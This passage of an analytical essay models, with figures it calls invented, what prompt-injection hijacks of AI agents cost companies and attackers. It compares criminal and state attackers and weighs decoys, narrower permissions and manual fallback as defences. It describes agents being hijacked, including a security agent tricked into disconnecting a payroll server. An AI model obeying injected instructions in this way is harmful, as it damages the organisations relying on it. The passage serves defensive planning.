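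An attacker can target many small companies at once. If 10,000 of them use the same agent, the invented figures imply 365 hijacks and about $18 million in losses a year, enough to reward a criminal who finds one injection that works on all of them. The companies depend on their supplier to fix the agent, but a single fix can protect them all, as Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak did for its customers.

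Criminal groups that attack many victims lose least when a decoy halts an agent. In the model, a group that uses disposable servers and keeps no shared records loses only $600 over 40 halted runs. The history of takedowns suggests that its weak points are its reputation and any reseller it depends on, which may take longer to replace than servers.

A state often needs access to one particular target, so it can't move on after a failure. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the target has a 50 per cent chance of having decoys, that decoys halt 80 per cent of runs, and that discovery would waste $2 million of preparation. A single run then has an expected loss of $800,000, compared with about $86,000 for the criminal group's 1,000 runs at the same level of decoy coverage. The example illustrates how much secrecy and a fixed target can raise the cost of a halted agent.

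Timing adds to the state's risk. Withers explains that sabotage in support of a military operation has to work at a chosen moment, so a delay of a few hours could defeat its purpose. Maschmeyer expects AI to change state operations least, because the speed it adds comes with a higher risk of discovery. A state can have people supervise its agents closely, but it then loses much of that speed. However, it can afford its own computing power and models, so bans and takedowns threaten it less than they threaten a criminal group.

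### What defenders can change

A defender can't choose how many hostile messages people send, but it can choose what its agents read and what they can do. The table applies some changes to the invented company:

| Change | Hijacks per year | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.65 | $730,000 |
| Agents read half as many outside items | 1.8 | $365,000 |
| Narrower permissions reduce the loss per hijack to $20,000 | 3.65 | $73,000 |
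| Attackers adapt and the hijack rate rises to 10% | 36.5 | $7.3 million |
| Attackers adapt, but permissions are narrower | 36.5 | $730,000 |

Narrower permissions reduce the loss from every hijack, however the attacker achieved it. A more resistant model could cut the hijack rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent and prevent as much loss at first, but attackers might undo this by finding a better prompt injection.

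Reading less outside material protects an agent only if it skips the material attackers would use. An agent that ignores strangers but trusts every message from a supplier is still vulnerable if someone breaks into the supplier's mailbox. The restriction may also cost more than it saves. If it halved the staff time saved by the mail agent described earlier, the company would lose $1 million in benefits to avoid $365,000 in losses from hijacks.

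Manual fallback means that people can take over when the company has to switch an agent off. If the company stops its agent for three days after each hijack and loses $50,000 a day, the interruption accounts for $150,000 of the $200,000 loss. Staff who could do half of the work by hand would save $75,000 per hijack, or about $274,000 a year. Withers warns that people lose such skills when they rely on automation for a long time, so staff would have to keep practising.

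A fallback also makes hasty security agents less dangerous. If an attacker tricks one into disconnecting the payroll server, somebody who understands the network can reconnect the server without waiting for the agent to detect its mistake.

Decoys protect the company that installs them much more than they hurt the attacker. If they halt 80 per cent of runs, the company faces only a fifth as many serious attempts by attacking agents, whatever other companies do. If only one of an attacker's 1,000 targets has decoys, the attacker loses less than one run on average and can still attack the other 999. Decoys would make attacks harder in general only if many organisations used them. That could happen fairly quickly if cloud providers included them in ordinary accounts, but attackers could easily learn to recognise identical decoys.
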